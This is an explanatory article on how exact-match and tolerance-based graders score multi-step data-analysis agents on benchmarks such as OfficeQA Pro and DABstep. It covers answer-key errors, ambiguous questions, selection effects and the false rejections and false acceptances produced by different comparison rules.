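# Exact-match grading of multi-step data-analysis agents: what it does to partly correct answers, and how graders are checked

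## What these benchmarks ask, and what exact match means

A data-analysis agent is a language model that answers a question about a set of files by working in steps. It searches the files, reads what looks relevant, writes and runs code on the numbers, inspects the output and continues until it has an answer. Researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare these agents.

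Many of these benchmarks grade only the final answer. For each question, the builders store one reference answer, the *answer key*. A *grader* (usually a short program, sometimes a person or another language model) compares the agent's answer with the key. Under *exact match*, the agent earns full marks if its answer equals the key and zero otherwise. An agent that finds the right table and runs the right calculation but gets the last digit wrong scores zero, the same as an agent that never opens a file.

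### One question, from start to verdict

In a sample question from *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, the agent has to take US federal individual income tax receipts, net of refunds, for the fiscal years 1929 to 1942, in billions of nominal dollars. It must fit a straight line to them by ordinary least squares, with the year as predictor, and return the slope and intercept in square brackets, both rounded to three decimals.

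The figures sit in a single issue of the *Treasury Bulletin*, but the agent has about 89,000 pages of Bulletins to search. It needs a table that reports individual income tax separately, after refunds and by fiscal year, and a neighbouring table may differ on any of those points. Then it copies fourteen numbers and probably converts them, since the Bulletins tend to print thousands or millions of dollars where the question wants billions. The regression itself is the easy part. Write *x* for the year, *y* for the receipts and a bar for an average:

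slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

intercept = ȳ − slope × x̄

For these fourteen years x̄ is 1935.5 and the sum under the fraction line is 227.5, whatever the receipts were.

As a made-up example, suppose the true line has a slope of exactly 0.1 and an intercept of exactly −192.5, so the answer key is [0.100, -192.500]. Receipts rose by $0.1 billion a year, and the line's value in year zero is −$192.5 billion. The year-zero value has no economic meaning and results from the instruction to leave the year untransformed. An agent that returns both numbers in the key gets full marks.

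Suppose the agent misreads one digit and its figure for 1942 is 100 million dollars too high. *Introducing OfficeQA*, Databricks' launch post for the benchmark, gives reading "508" as "608" as an example of this kind of error. The slope changes by 0.1 × 6.5 / 227.5, or about 0.003. The intercept changes by about 5.5, because it is the fitted line's value at year zero, and the small change in slope is multiplied over more than nineteen centuries. The agent returns [0.103, -198.023] and scores zero.

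An agent can also read every figure correctly and still get no credit. If it rounds the slope to three decimals before computing the intercept, the slope can be off by up to 0.0005, and multiplying that error by 1935.5 can shift the intercept by almost 1. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave agents the right pages in clean text, most of the remaining errors were either in final precision, such as rounding too early, or from using wrong formulas on the harder statistical questions.

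The grader was right in all of these cases, but it can also be wrong. If an agent returns [0.1, -192.5] and the key has the same numbers in a different format, a program that compares the two strings character by character will mark the answer wrong. Marking a correct answer wrong is called a *false rejection*. To prevent it, builders use *quasi-exact match*, in which the grader first removes formatting differences and then allows a small stated *tolerance*, the largest numerical difference from the key that still counts as correct.

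A tolerance can make a grader mark a wrong answer correct, which is called a *false acceptance*. For example, a grader that accepted anything within 5% of the key would pass [0.103, -198.023], since both numbers are within about 3%, and the agent that misread a digit would get full marks. Loosening a grader tends to reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances. In practice people use the term "exact match" loosely. The rule that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call exact match already allows variations in punctuation, mathematical symbols and common abbreviations.

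### Three benchmarks

DABstep comes from the payments company Adyen and from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) describes some 450 tasks drawn from anonymised queries inside Adyen. The agent gets a table of more than 138,000 card payments, a file of over 1,000 fee rules, some smaller tables and a manual on how payment fees work. One task asks which fee rules applied to a certain shop on the tenth day of 2023. No file contains the answer, so the agent has to look up the shop's merchant type, work out its monthly payment statistics, including its fraud rate, learn from the manual how these affect fees, and filter the rules accordingly. The 72 easy tasks mostly need a single data file. The 378 hard tasks usually need several files and the manual, and the builders produced them from only 23 core questions by changing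 the month, the merchant or a threshold. This makes lucky guesses less useful, but it also means the hard set contains far fewer than 378 independent problems. The builders keep most of the answer keys secret and score submissions through a public leaderboard.

OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions over the Treasury Bulletins, which came out monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The collection holds more than 26 million numbers, and the issues from before 1996 are scans of paper. The income-tax question can be answered from a single issue, but 11% of the questions draw on three or more, and 22% need a figure from the web, such as an old exchange rate. Ninety-nine per cent of the answers are numerical. After discarding questions that models could answer from memory, the benchmark's builders had 246 left. They ran the two strongest agents of the day on these and moved every question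 that both answered correctly to a separate easy set. OfficeQA Pro consists of the remaining questions, each of which at least one of the two agents had failed, so low early scores were partly a result of the selection.

QRData tests statistical and causal reasoning, and each question comes with its own data. DSGym, a framework for running data-science agents on several benchmarks with common tools, includes 153 QRData tasks whose answer is a number. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right method, such as deciding which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of a treatment. QRData is a useful complement to the other two benchmarks because the agent has no archive to search or fee manual to interpret, so a wrong number is less likely to come from a failed search.

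### Why the builders chose exact match

The most obvious reason to grade by exact match is that it saves time and money. The main results in *DABstep* cover sixteen models on about 450 tasks, or roughly 7,200 answers. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 240 hours, plus about 15 more for every new model. A program can compare 7,200 short strings in moments and at almost no cost. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks whose outputs include reports and spreadsheets, relies on human experts for grading, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call onerous.

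Exact match also gives the same answer the same grade every time. Anyone who has the key can rerun the grader to check a published score, and a leaderboard can apply one rule to submissions made a year apart. Databricks researchers also wanted questions that developers could use to train agents as well as test them, without a human or language model judging the answers.

The obvious alternative to human experts is an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the agent's answer and grades it. Egg and colleagues decided against one because of potential bias and the cost of running it. They cite earlier research for the bias and report no trial of a judge on their own tasks, so their choice is better evidence that researchers distrust LLM judges than that a judge would have graded answers about payment fees badly. The distrust has a practical basis, because a judge makes errors of its own, and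 scores may no longer be comparable after its developer replaces it with a newer version.

Databricks also argues in its launch post that "Close is not good enough" for its business customers, because an invoice number that is off by one can do great damage and a revenue forecast that is off by 5% can lead to bad decisions. This is plainly right for invoice numbers, since a nearly correct identifier identifies something else, but the argument is weaker for estimates. The same post describes an agent that summed five years of federal debt holdings from a June issue, although the September issue had revised the figures. Its total differed from the answer key by 21 million dollars, or 0.01%. Exact match gives that answer zero, but whether the error would have harmed a reader depends on what the figure was for.

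### What they gave up

An exact-match grader needs a short answer that is either right or wrong, and much analytical work doesn't have one. A manager who learns that fraud went up in March will want to know why, and what to do about it. Two competent analysts could write good but different memos in response, and neither would match a stored answer. Egg and colleagues left out analytical reports, narrative summaries and recommendations, which they describe as deliberately trading variety for reliable scoring. They plan to add clarifying questions and open exploration of a dataset in later versions.

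Benchmarks that keep the open-ended work are harder to grade. For example, Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark requires agents to produce finished legal documents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, experts wrote criteria for every task, with a median of 56 per task, but the grade still depends on an LLM judge that goes through them.

Exact-match benchmarks can partly resemble open-ended work if their questions require a number that only a long analysis would produce. The income-tax question does this, but the grader is given only the two numbers at the end of the analysis.

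### Scores since 2025

In early 2025, the best of the sixteen models tested in *DABstep*, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 14.55% of the hard tasks (55 of 378) and 76.39% of the easy ones. If the 23 core questions each have about the same number of variants, an agent could solve 55 hard tasks by mastering three or four of those questions. Egg and colleagues used a simple setup, with a standard prompt and a ten-step limit for most models, and they call the results a lower bound.

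Later agents beat that figure. Google's DS-STAR, an agent built for data science, ranked first on the leaderboard on September 18, 2025, according to sysdesign-wiki's *DABStep*, and the score aggregator Wizwand lists it at 45.24% on the hard tasks. Both sources are second-hand, and agents now score well above 45.24%. By August 2026, Adyen had closed the validated ranking on its *DABStep Leaderboard* to new entries and announced that a second version of the benchmark would launch within weeks. The benchmark's builders had checked the top submissions in the validated ranking themselves. An unvalidated ranking stayed open.

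Wizwand lists Kimi K2 Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, at 63.68% on "QRData Verified". That set may not match the 153 numerical tasks in DSGym, so the figure is only a rough indication of difficulty.

More results have been published for OfficeQA Pro. In March 2026, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran three agents on the original PDF files. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.1% (64 of the 133 questions), the one built on GPT-5.4 scored 36.1%, and the one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 18.1%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 69.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5, and 66.9% for Claude Opus 5. Two percentage points on this benchmark equal about three questions, so the order of those last three models means little.

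Some of the 21-point rise from 48.1% to 69.0% in six months is progress, but the two scores come from different *harnesses*, meaning the software, tools, document format and limits under which an agent takes the test. Anthropic supplied the Bulletins as extracted text, so the agent did not have to decipher old scans. Anthropic warns in its system card that OfficeQA scores depend heavily on such choices, and cites a run by Databricks in which Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, read the documents as images and scored 57.9%. A fairer starting point for the 69.0% is the 56.4% that GPT-5.4 reached in March on text that Databricks had already extracted, though the tools still differed. Fable 5.1 has also had a successor since November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newer model, compares it with rivals on fourteen benchmarks, which do not include OfficeQA.

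For a human comparison, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave 30 questions from the easy and hard sets to three people who had helped write the benchmark. Nobody got a question they had written. Working from the full archive, the annotators averaged 34.6%, against 50.0% for the three agents on the same PDFs. When given the right pages, the annotators averaged 51.1% and the agents 71.1%. Thirty questions is a small sample. The annotators' most common mistake was to pick a figure subtly different from the correct one, such as total public debt securities instead of interest-bearing ones. They also lost marks after finishing the analysis, by answering in trillions when the question specified millions, or by typing 0.8525 for 0.88525.

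## Writing questions that have one correct answer

A program that compares answers flawlessly will still misgrade them if the answer key is wrong or the question has a second correct answer that differs from the key. Preventing these errors takes a lot of human work. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Data Agent Benchmark, a set of 104 database questions that is separate from DABstep. The team spent about 50 hours on each of the benchmark's 17 datasets, from collecting the data to validating the answers, or roughly eight hours per question.

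### Choices the wording has to settle

Plenty of questions sound precise and still have two defensible answers. Six choices often cause this:

| Choice | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal or calendar year | US defence spending in 1940 | The total for July 1939 to June 1940, or for January to December 1940 |
| First or revised figure | US liabilities to foreigners in March 2013 | The figure in the September 2013 *Treasury Bulletin*, or the revised one in the December issue |
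| Population or sample variance | The variance of 2, 4 and 6 | 2.67 or 4 |
| When to round | 1.4 + 1.4 + 1.4, to the nearest whole number | 4 after rounding the sum, 3 after rounding each number first |
| Units | A share of 12% | 12 or 0.12 |
| Missing values | The average of 10, 20 and a blank | 15 if the blank drops out, 10 if it counts as zero |

The annotators who wrote questions for OfficeQA Pro had instructions to distinguish fiscal from calendar years and real from nominal dollars. One sample question in *OfficeQA Pro* asks for the difference between US defence spending in 1940 and in 1953, adjusted for inflation. It specifies calendar months, the exact price index, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis as the index's source, and rounding to the nearest hundredth. But the question as printed doesn't give a unit, so "the nearest hundredth" could mean the nearest cent or, if the answer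 is in millions of dollars, the nearest $10,000.

Many statistical terms have more than one standard definition. The sample variance of *n* figures is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the population variance, so for fourteen annual figures it is 7.7% higher, which is far too large a difference for exact match. *OfficeQA Pro* lists using the sample variance instead of the population variance among the agents' mistakes. That is fair if the question made clear which one to use. If it asked only for "the variance", the question writer is at least as much to blame as the agent. The same is true when a question asks for a p-value without saying whether the test is one-sided.

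Builders can settle some choices once for all the tasks instead of repeating them in every question. OfficeQA Pro has standing instructions to keep full precision during the calculation and to use the latest revised figure unless the question specifies otherwise. In DABstep, many fee rules have blank fields. A blank under "account type" could mean that the rule covers every type of account, or that nobody filled in the field. In a sample run printed by Egg and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that let a blank match any shop. Code that required a value would have dropped those rules and returned a different list. A manual can define what a blank means for all the tasks.

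If a question refers to the present, its correct answer can change over time. Ma and colleagues ask about "the past 6 quarters" in one question, so they tell the agent to assume that today is 26 October 2022. They left out questions that depend on live outside data and open-ended questions, such as why sales are going down, because neither kind has a single stable answer. For a question about exponential moving averages of patent filings, they specify a smoothing factor of 0.2. This may not be enough, because the calculation also needs a starting value, which software packages choose in different ways.

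### How OfficeQA Pro's builders checked the keys

Databricks researchers wrote the first questions and answers, and annotators from two data-labelling companies, SuperAnnotate and Turing, added more. For each question, a new annotator then received the source PDF pages and worked out the answer again. If the two answers differed, a third annotator reviewed the question.

This catches copying errors, arithmetic slips and wording that two people read differently. It is much less likely to catch an answer key based on the wrong page, because the new annotator had the same pages as the writer and neither would have seen a revised figure in a later issue.

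The builders then ran AI agents on the full task in two rounds. Human reviewers examined each question on which agents gave conflicting answers to find the cause. They left the question unchanged if the agent had made a mistake, rewrote it if the agent's answer was equally correct under the current wording, and corrected the answer key if the agent was right and the key was wrong.

Agents that search the whole archive can find pages that the annotators never opened, so this check complements the human one well. But the reviewers only examined cases where the agents' answers conflicted with the key. According to *OfficeQA Pro*, agents often stop at the first plausible figure and miss later revisions, even when their instructions ask for the most recent figure. If an annotator stopped at the same figure, the agents' answers would have matched the key and the reviewers would not have examined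 it.

Parsewise, a company that sells document-analysis software, reports that revised figures in later Bulletins superseded the published answers to 15 of the 133 questions. Under the benchmark's standing instruction, most such answers would be wrong. Parsewise scored 58.65% (78 questions) against the published answers and gives itself 69.92% (93 questions) after the revisions. It gained all 15 disputed questions, which isn't surprising because its own system found the discrepancies. The company has an interest in the result, and its higher score can't be fairly compared with other agents' scores until somebody regrades those agents with the same revised answers. Parsewise has sent its findings to Databricks, which had already revised some questions after outside users suggested changes on GitHub.

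Ma and colleagues also had two authors independently solve every question. When the two disagreed about an answer, the cause was almost always ambiguous wording. The team reworded the question and had another author solve the new version, repeating this until the intended answer was clear. Unlike the OfficeQA Pro team, they could take their answers from clean data before deliberately scrambling it, so they didn't have to recover the answers from the scrambled version that the agents see.

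A mismatch between two people's answers can also be caused by the grader. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* treats this as a separate category of flaw, alongside ambiguous questions and wrong keys, and gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4". Such grading errors can make a set of keys look worse than it is. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, a second annotator answered 180 questions without seeing the keys. The annotator's answers to numerical questions matched the keys only 81.8% of the time. Much of the shortfall arose because the keys were bare numbers, while the annotator often wrote out the whole derivation, which the strict grader could fail to match. The researchers had to check the eight numerical mismatches by hand to find out which ones mattered.

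### Removing the easy questions

After checking the keys, OfficeQA Pro's builders removed questions that models could answer without any documents, since a memorised answer would earn full marks for no analysis. Some models could even give the average forward interest rates implied by Treasury yields in December 1995, to the nearest hundredth. The builders used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 for this filter, and newer models can answer some of the remaining questions from memory. As of March 2026, every model tested still got fewer than 3% of OfficeQA Pro's questions right that way.

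OfficeQA Pro leaves out 113 of the original 246 questions because two agents had both answered them correctly. The two agents ran on the same two models, and removing those questions puts both agents at a disadvantage in later comparisons.

A simplified example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Take three equally good agents, each able to answer 68% of the questions, with weaknesses that have nothing to do with one another. Agents A and B can both answer 0.68 × 0.68, or 46%, of the questions, which happens to match 113 out of 246. After the builders remove those, A can answer only 40% of what is left:

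(0.68 × 0.32) / (1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.40

The same goes for B. Agent C was not used in the selection and still scores 68%, so it appears far better than A and B, although all three are equally good. Real agents tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the distortion will be smaller in practice, but in the same direction.

The published scores are consistent with this. Databricks researchers later ran eleven models in the same custom agent on OfficeQA Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.6% and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 57.1%, while GPT-5.1 scored 45.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in the selection, scored 42.9%, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's update may simply not have improved the model on this kind of work, but some of the apparent progress at Anthropic and OpenAI probably comes from how the builders chose the questions.

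Selecting questions that agents fail also raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose 12 of the 246 keys, about 5%, were wrong. The two agents would almost never have matched a wrong key, so nearly all 12 questions would be among the 133 selected, making up about 9% of them.

### DABstep's 378 hard tasks

DABstep attaches a format instruction to every question. For example, the answer to a question about which fee rules applied to a shop on a certain day must be a comma-separated list, an empty string if the list is empty, or "Not Applicable" if the question has no applicable answer. These instructions prevent many disputes about format, but an agent that finds no matching rules still has to choose between the empty string and "Not Applicable".

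Adyen's benchmark has public answer keys for only a small developer set. The keys in Databricks' *OfficeQA* repository were public on GitHub until May 2026, when Databricks moved them behind an access gate. Hidden keys are harder to memorise but also harder to audit. Adyen tells entrants on the leaderboard that every question has only one correct answer, but they cannot check this against the keys for most of the questions.

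Egg and colleagues count 95 core questions behind the full benchmark. The 378 hard tasks come from 23 of them, so each of the other 72 must correspond to one of the 72 easy tasks. Each hard core question therefore has about 16 variants on average, which differ in details such as the month or the merchant. An agent's results on all the variants of a question are a better measure of whether it has mastered the method than a single answer.

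The variants add much less information about how many different methods an agent has mastered. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem, which also arises when they interview several people from the same household:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of variants per core question, and *ρ* is the within-group correlation, a measure of how strongly success on one variant goes with success on another. If *ρ* is 0, the variants are as good as independent questions and the effective sample size is 378. If *ρ* is 1, an agent solves either all the variants of a core question or none of them, and the effective sample size is 23. For a correlation of 0.5:

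378 / (1 + 15.4 × 0.5) = 378 / 8.7 ≈ 43

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and anyone with an agent's task-by-task results could estimate it instead. Even a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the effective sample size to about 92. The formula also assumes that every core question has the same number of variants, and an uneven split would reduce the effective sample size further.

If the 378 tasks were independent, a score like DS-STAR's 45.24% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. With an effective sample of 43, the margin is about ±15 points. Comparing two agents on the same tasks is somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, but a small gap is still weak evidence that one agent is better. In early 2025, o4-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 55 hard tasks to 52, and that gap of three tasks is much smaller than the average number of variants of one core question.

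A mistake in one core question can also spread to its variants. If the builders misread the fee manual when working out the core question's answer, then reused the same code for the variants, about 16 answer keys would be wrong, or 4% of the hard set.

### Audits of answer keys

Some of the best evidence on wrong answer keys comes from text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Each question has a reference query. The grader runs both queries and compares their results, so a mistake in the reference query can produce a wrong key.

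*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited two of these benchmarks, covering 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries. An AI agent tested each reference query against the database and reported possible problems. Two researchers independently checked every flagged question, and the team of four discussed disagreements. They confirmed 228 of 274 flags on BIRD and 70 of 79 on Spider. They then looked for similar mistakes elsewhere and added those found by an earlier audit of BIRD, which brought the totals to 263 flawed BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 flawed Spider questions (62.8%). Another version of the study, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues), put the Spider rate at 66.1%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

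The flaws had four causes, and some questions had more than one:

| Cause | Example | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | A search within 5 km of a point swaps latitude and longitude | 77 | 37 |
| The annotator misunderstood the data | A query about schools also includes school districts | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator lacked subject knowledge | Enrolment figures that include kindergarten stand in for grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
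| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

BIRD and Spider had both gone through review. Two annotators worked on each BIRD question independently, followed by an expert. Spider's builders corrected 45% of their examples in one round of validation and 5% in the next. A low correction rate in the last round is weak evidence that the answer keys are right, because the reviewers may share a wrong assumption about the data.

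To measure the effect on scores, Jin, Zhu and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them and reran 16 agents. For the average agent, 16.4 answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong, so about a quarter of the verdicts changed while the average score rose by only eight points. The agent CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Before the corrections, the sample ranked the agents much as the full set does, with a correlation of 0.85, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the new order.

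Some of the changes reflect clearer questions rather than better grading, because the researchers rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the background notes that accompany them. But in 12 cases CHESS went from wrong to right when only the reference query was corrected. In five of those, CHESS had counted correctly, while the annotator had counted rows instead of distinct items, so that a patient with three records, for example, would count three times. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had passed two questions by making the same mistake as the annotator, and it failed them after the correction.

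These error rates show that a large share of questions can still be flawed after double annotation and expert review. The rates don't apply directly to OfficeQA Pro or DABstep, whose builders had far fewer questions to check than BIRD's.

### What wrong keys do to scores

If 5% of the keys in a benchmark are wrong, an agent that answers every question correctly will fail on those questions and score about 95%. On OfficeQA Pro, 5% would be about seven of the 133 questions. More generally, if *w* is the share of wrong keys, *a* is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly, and *b* is how often its answer matches a wrong key:

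score = (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *b*

The 95% ceiling assumes that *b* is zero. An agent can score above 95% if it makes the same mistakes as the annotators or has seen the answer keys, so such a score is a reason for suspicion.

The share of flawed questions in an audit is usually higher than *w* because many flawed questions still produce the right verdict. An agent may happen to read an ambiguous question as the annotator did, or a faulty reference query may return the correct result on that particular database. In the BIRD sample, 48 of the 100 questions needed correction. If agents could not score on any of those 48, the highest possible score would have been 52%, but CHESS scored 62% before the corrections and was only in seventh place.

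As agents improve, wrong keys cause a larger share of their zeros. Suppose again that 5% of the keys are wrong and that the agent never matches them. An agent that is right 60% of the time scores 57%, and only 3 of its 43 zeros per hundred questions are for correct answers. An agent that is right 95% of the time scores about 90%, and nearly half of its zeros are for correct answers.

Builders can use this to find wrong keys if their agents are strong enough. For OfficeQA Pro V2, the successor to the original benchmark, Databricks generated questions with an automated pipeline and checked them with independent solver agents and human reviewers. Off-the-shelf agents average only 26% on the finished set. When agents fail that often, most of their disagreements with the key will be their own mistakes, so human reviewers have to check many disagreements to find each wrong key.

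## Writing the comparison rule

A grader with a correct key still needs a rule for deciding when two differently written answers count as the same. The simplest rule compares them character by character. DSGym's default scorer does this and, according to *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026), treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. DABstep's rule allows much more variation in how an answer is written.

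### DABstep's scoring algorithm

Egg and colleagues describe a rule with four steps:

1. **Normalise.** The grader puts the answer and the key into lower case and trims the spaces around them.
2. **Compare as numbers.** If both can be read as numbers, the grader drops currency symbols and thousands separators, so that "$1,234.56" becomes 1234.56. The answer is correct if it is within a small tolerance of the key.
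3. **Compare as lists.** If both look like lists, the grader splits them at the commas or semicolons and sorts the elements. Lists of different lengths don't match. Otherwise the grader takes the elements in pairs and puts each pair through the whole procedure from step 1. One mismatch fails the list.
4. **Compare as text.** The grader removes punctuation and extra spaces. If the two strings still differ, it calculates a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the answer passes if the score is above 0.95.

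One common similarity score starts from the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. If two strings have the same length and differ in one character, their similarity is 1 − 1/length. At 20 characters that is exactly 0.95, which fails, and at 21 it is 0.952, which passes. Egg and colleagues included this step to forgive minor typos, but the names of the card schemes in their data, such as "SwiftCharge" and "NexPay", are far too short to benefit. The answers that are long enough include identifiers, in which a single wrong character matters.

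The description is inconsistent about order and tolerance. The text says that the grader ignores the order of a list unless the task requires one, while the pseudocode sorts every list. The text gives 0.0001 as an example of the numerical tolerance, and the pseudocode gives 0.01. Neither says whether the tolerance is absolute or relative. With *x* for the answer, *k* for the key and *ε* for the tolerance, the two kinds are:

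absolute: |*x* − *k*| ≤ *ε*

relative: |*x* − *k*| / |*k*| ≤ *ε*

Suppose the key is a fraud rate of 0.0812 and the agent returns 0.0890, which is almost 10% too high. The two differ by 0.0078, so an absolute tolerance of 0.01 accepts the answer, while an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 rejects it. Relative tolerances of 0.01 and 0.0001 both reject it too. But with a relative tolerance of 0.01, or 1%, fee rule 709 would match fee rule 704, because list elements also go through the number step, even though these numbers are only labels.

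The published description doesn't specify which tolerance the leaderboard applies. The benchmark's launch post, *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning (DABStep)* (Egg, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025), mentions an "adaptive tolerance" but gives no figure. If the tolerance changes with the size of the numbers, both 0.0001 and 0.01 could be in use. The evaluation code on Hugging Face passes each answer and its key to a function in a separate file, scorer.py, which Egg and colleagues changed after its first release in an update labelled as a fix. The builders also checked the scorer against human verdicts on 75 answers, but this check covers answers like 0.0890 only if the sample included some.

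The choice of tolerance can affect correct answers too. The launch post prints part of a 220-line reference solution to a question about how a merchant's yearly fees would change if it switched to another business category. One function rounds total fees to the cent, and the last line rounds the difference between two yearly costs to six decimals. If the code rounds each yearly cost once before subtracting, the answer of an agent that keeps full precision can differ from the reference answer by up to a cent. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 would accept these full-precision answers, while 0.0001 would reject nearly all of them.

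### OfficeQA Pro's relative error

*OfficeQA Pro*'s rule calculates the relative error of an answer *x* against the correct value *k*, |*x* − *k*| / |*k*|, and accepts the answer if the error is at or below a threshold. In the paper's example, the answer is 543.1 million and the correct value is 543 million. The relative error is 0.1 / 543, or about 0.018%, so the answer fails at a threshold of 0.0% and passes at 0.1%.

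The default tolerance is 0.0%, so the numbers must be equal after the grader accounts for formatting. This fails answers that are off only by rounding, but even a 0.1% tolerance would undermine part of what the benchmark tests. It would accept the unrevised federal debt total, which is only 0.01% off, and many other answers based on superseded figures.

*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, gives partial credit for OfficeQA answers. It compares each answer with the key at five relative tolerances: 0, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. Each tolerance *t* has a weight of 1 / (1 + 20*t*), so the zero tolerance counts three times as much as the 10% tolerance. The score is the weighted share of tolerances at which the answer matches. If the key has several numbers, all of them must match. The answer of 543.1 million scores 0.70. The regression from the agent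 that misread one digit, [0.103, -198.023] against a key of [0.100, -192.500], scores 0.25. Both get zero under the default rule, so an average of these scores can't be compared with an ordinary OfficeQA percentage.

### Ten answers under three rules

The table below applies three rules to ten made-up answers. The first compares raw strings. The other two follow DABstep's pseudocode, including the sorted lists and the similarity test, and differ only in how they compare numbers. One uses an absolute tolerance of 0.01, and the other uses a relative tolerance of 0.1%. Both remove percentage signs and currency symbols.

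| Question asks for | Key | Agent's answer | Correct? | Raw string | Absolute, 0.01 | Relative, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ratio | 0.2 | 0.20 | Yes | False rejection | Pass | Pass |
| An average payment | 1234.56 | $1,234.56 | Yes | False rejection | Pass | Pass |
| A fraud rate | 0.0812 | 0.0890 | No | Fail | False acceptance | Fail |
| Total fees | 1284530.17 | 1284530.15 | Yes | False rejection | False rejection | Pass |
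| A count of payments | 138000 | 137950 | No | Fail | Fail | False acceptance |
| A balance | 0 | 0.0000001 | Yes | False rejection | Pass | False rejection |
| A share | 12% | 0.12 | Yes | False rejection | False rejection | False rejection |
| Two card schemes, any order | NexPay, SwiftCharge | SwiftCharge, NexPay | Yes | False rejection | Pass | Pass |
| Two card schemes, highest fees first | NexPay, SwiftCharge | SwiftCharge, NexPay | No | Fail | False acceptance | False acceptance |
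| A 21-character identifier | NL7Q4XK82MZP05TRW9B3C | NL7Q4XK82MZP05TRW9B3D | No | Fail | False acceptance | False acceptance |

The total that is two cents off counts as correct here, assuming the question didn't say whether to round each fee before adding them up. If it did say, the agent made a mistake, and the relative tolerance is the rule that wrongly accepts the total.

Raw string matching produces six false rejections and no false acceptances. The other two rules each produce two false rejections and three false acceptances, though not on the same answers. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is large relative to a fraud rate of 0.08 but negligible relative to a total of 1.3 million. A relative tolerance of 0.1% works well for both, but it allows an error of 138 on a count of 138,000, so an agent can pass even if a faulty filter drops 50 payments. A tighter tolerance would fix the grading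 of the count but not of the last two rows, where the grader never compares quantities.

A relative tolerance also fails when the key is zero, because any error is infinitely large relative to zero. An example in *custom scorers*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, avoids dividing by zero by checking whether |*x* − *k*| ≤ *ε*|*k*|, but it still accepts only zero when the key is zero. The usual remedy is to add a small absolute tolerance. The stricter of the two graders that Zheng and Hsu built for QRData combines a relative tolerance of 2% with an absolute tolerance of 0.000001, and would accept the balance in the table. For spreadsheet cells, *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* allows a relative error of 1%, but switches to an absolute tolerance of 0.01 when either value is zero. This is risky for small rates, because an agent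 that returns 0 for a fraud rate of 0.009 would pass.

The comparison rule also needs to cover the order of items in a list. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, instructs its grader to check order only if the question asks for a ranking, and to accept any order among tied items. A grader can follow this only if the key records which questions ask for a ranking. DABstep's pseudocode receives only the two answers, so it doesn't have this information.

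### Errors that normalisation introduces

Cleaning up an answer can remove part of its meaning. GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, has a scorer on Hugging Face that deletes dollar signs, percentage signs and commas before it converts an answer to a number, and then requires the number to equal the key exactly. "12%" becomes 12, which is marked wrong if the key is 0.12. "0.12%" becomes 0.12 and matches that key, although it is a hundred times too small. Zheng and Hsu's strict grader allows a factor of 100 for percentage answers, presumably so that 0.12 can match 12%. But an agent that is wrong by a factor of 100, which is a common mistake with percentages, may then pass too. It is safer to state the unit in the question and have the grader convert "12%" to 0.12 instead of deleting the sign.

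Removing punctuation causes a similar problem in DABstep. A sample question in the launch post asks for a code and a cost in one answer, such as "E:346.49". This is neither a number nor a comma-separated list, so under the published description it goes to the text step, where removing punctuation leaves "e34649". The answer "E:34649", with a cost a hundred times too high, becomes the same string and passes. The answer "E:346.490" fails because the extra zero, one character in seven, lowers the similarity to well below 0.95, although it would make no difference if the answer were only a number.

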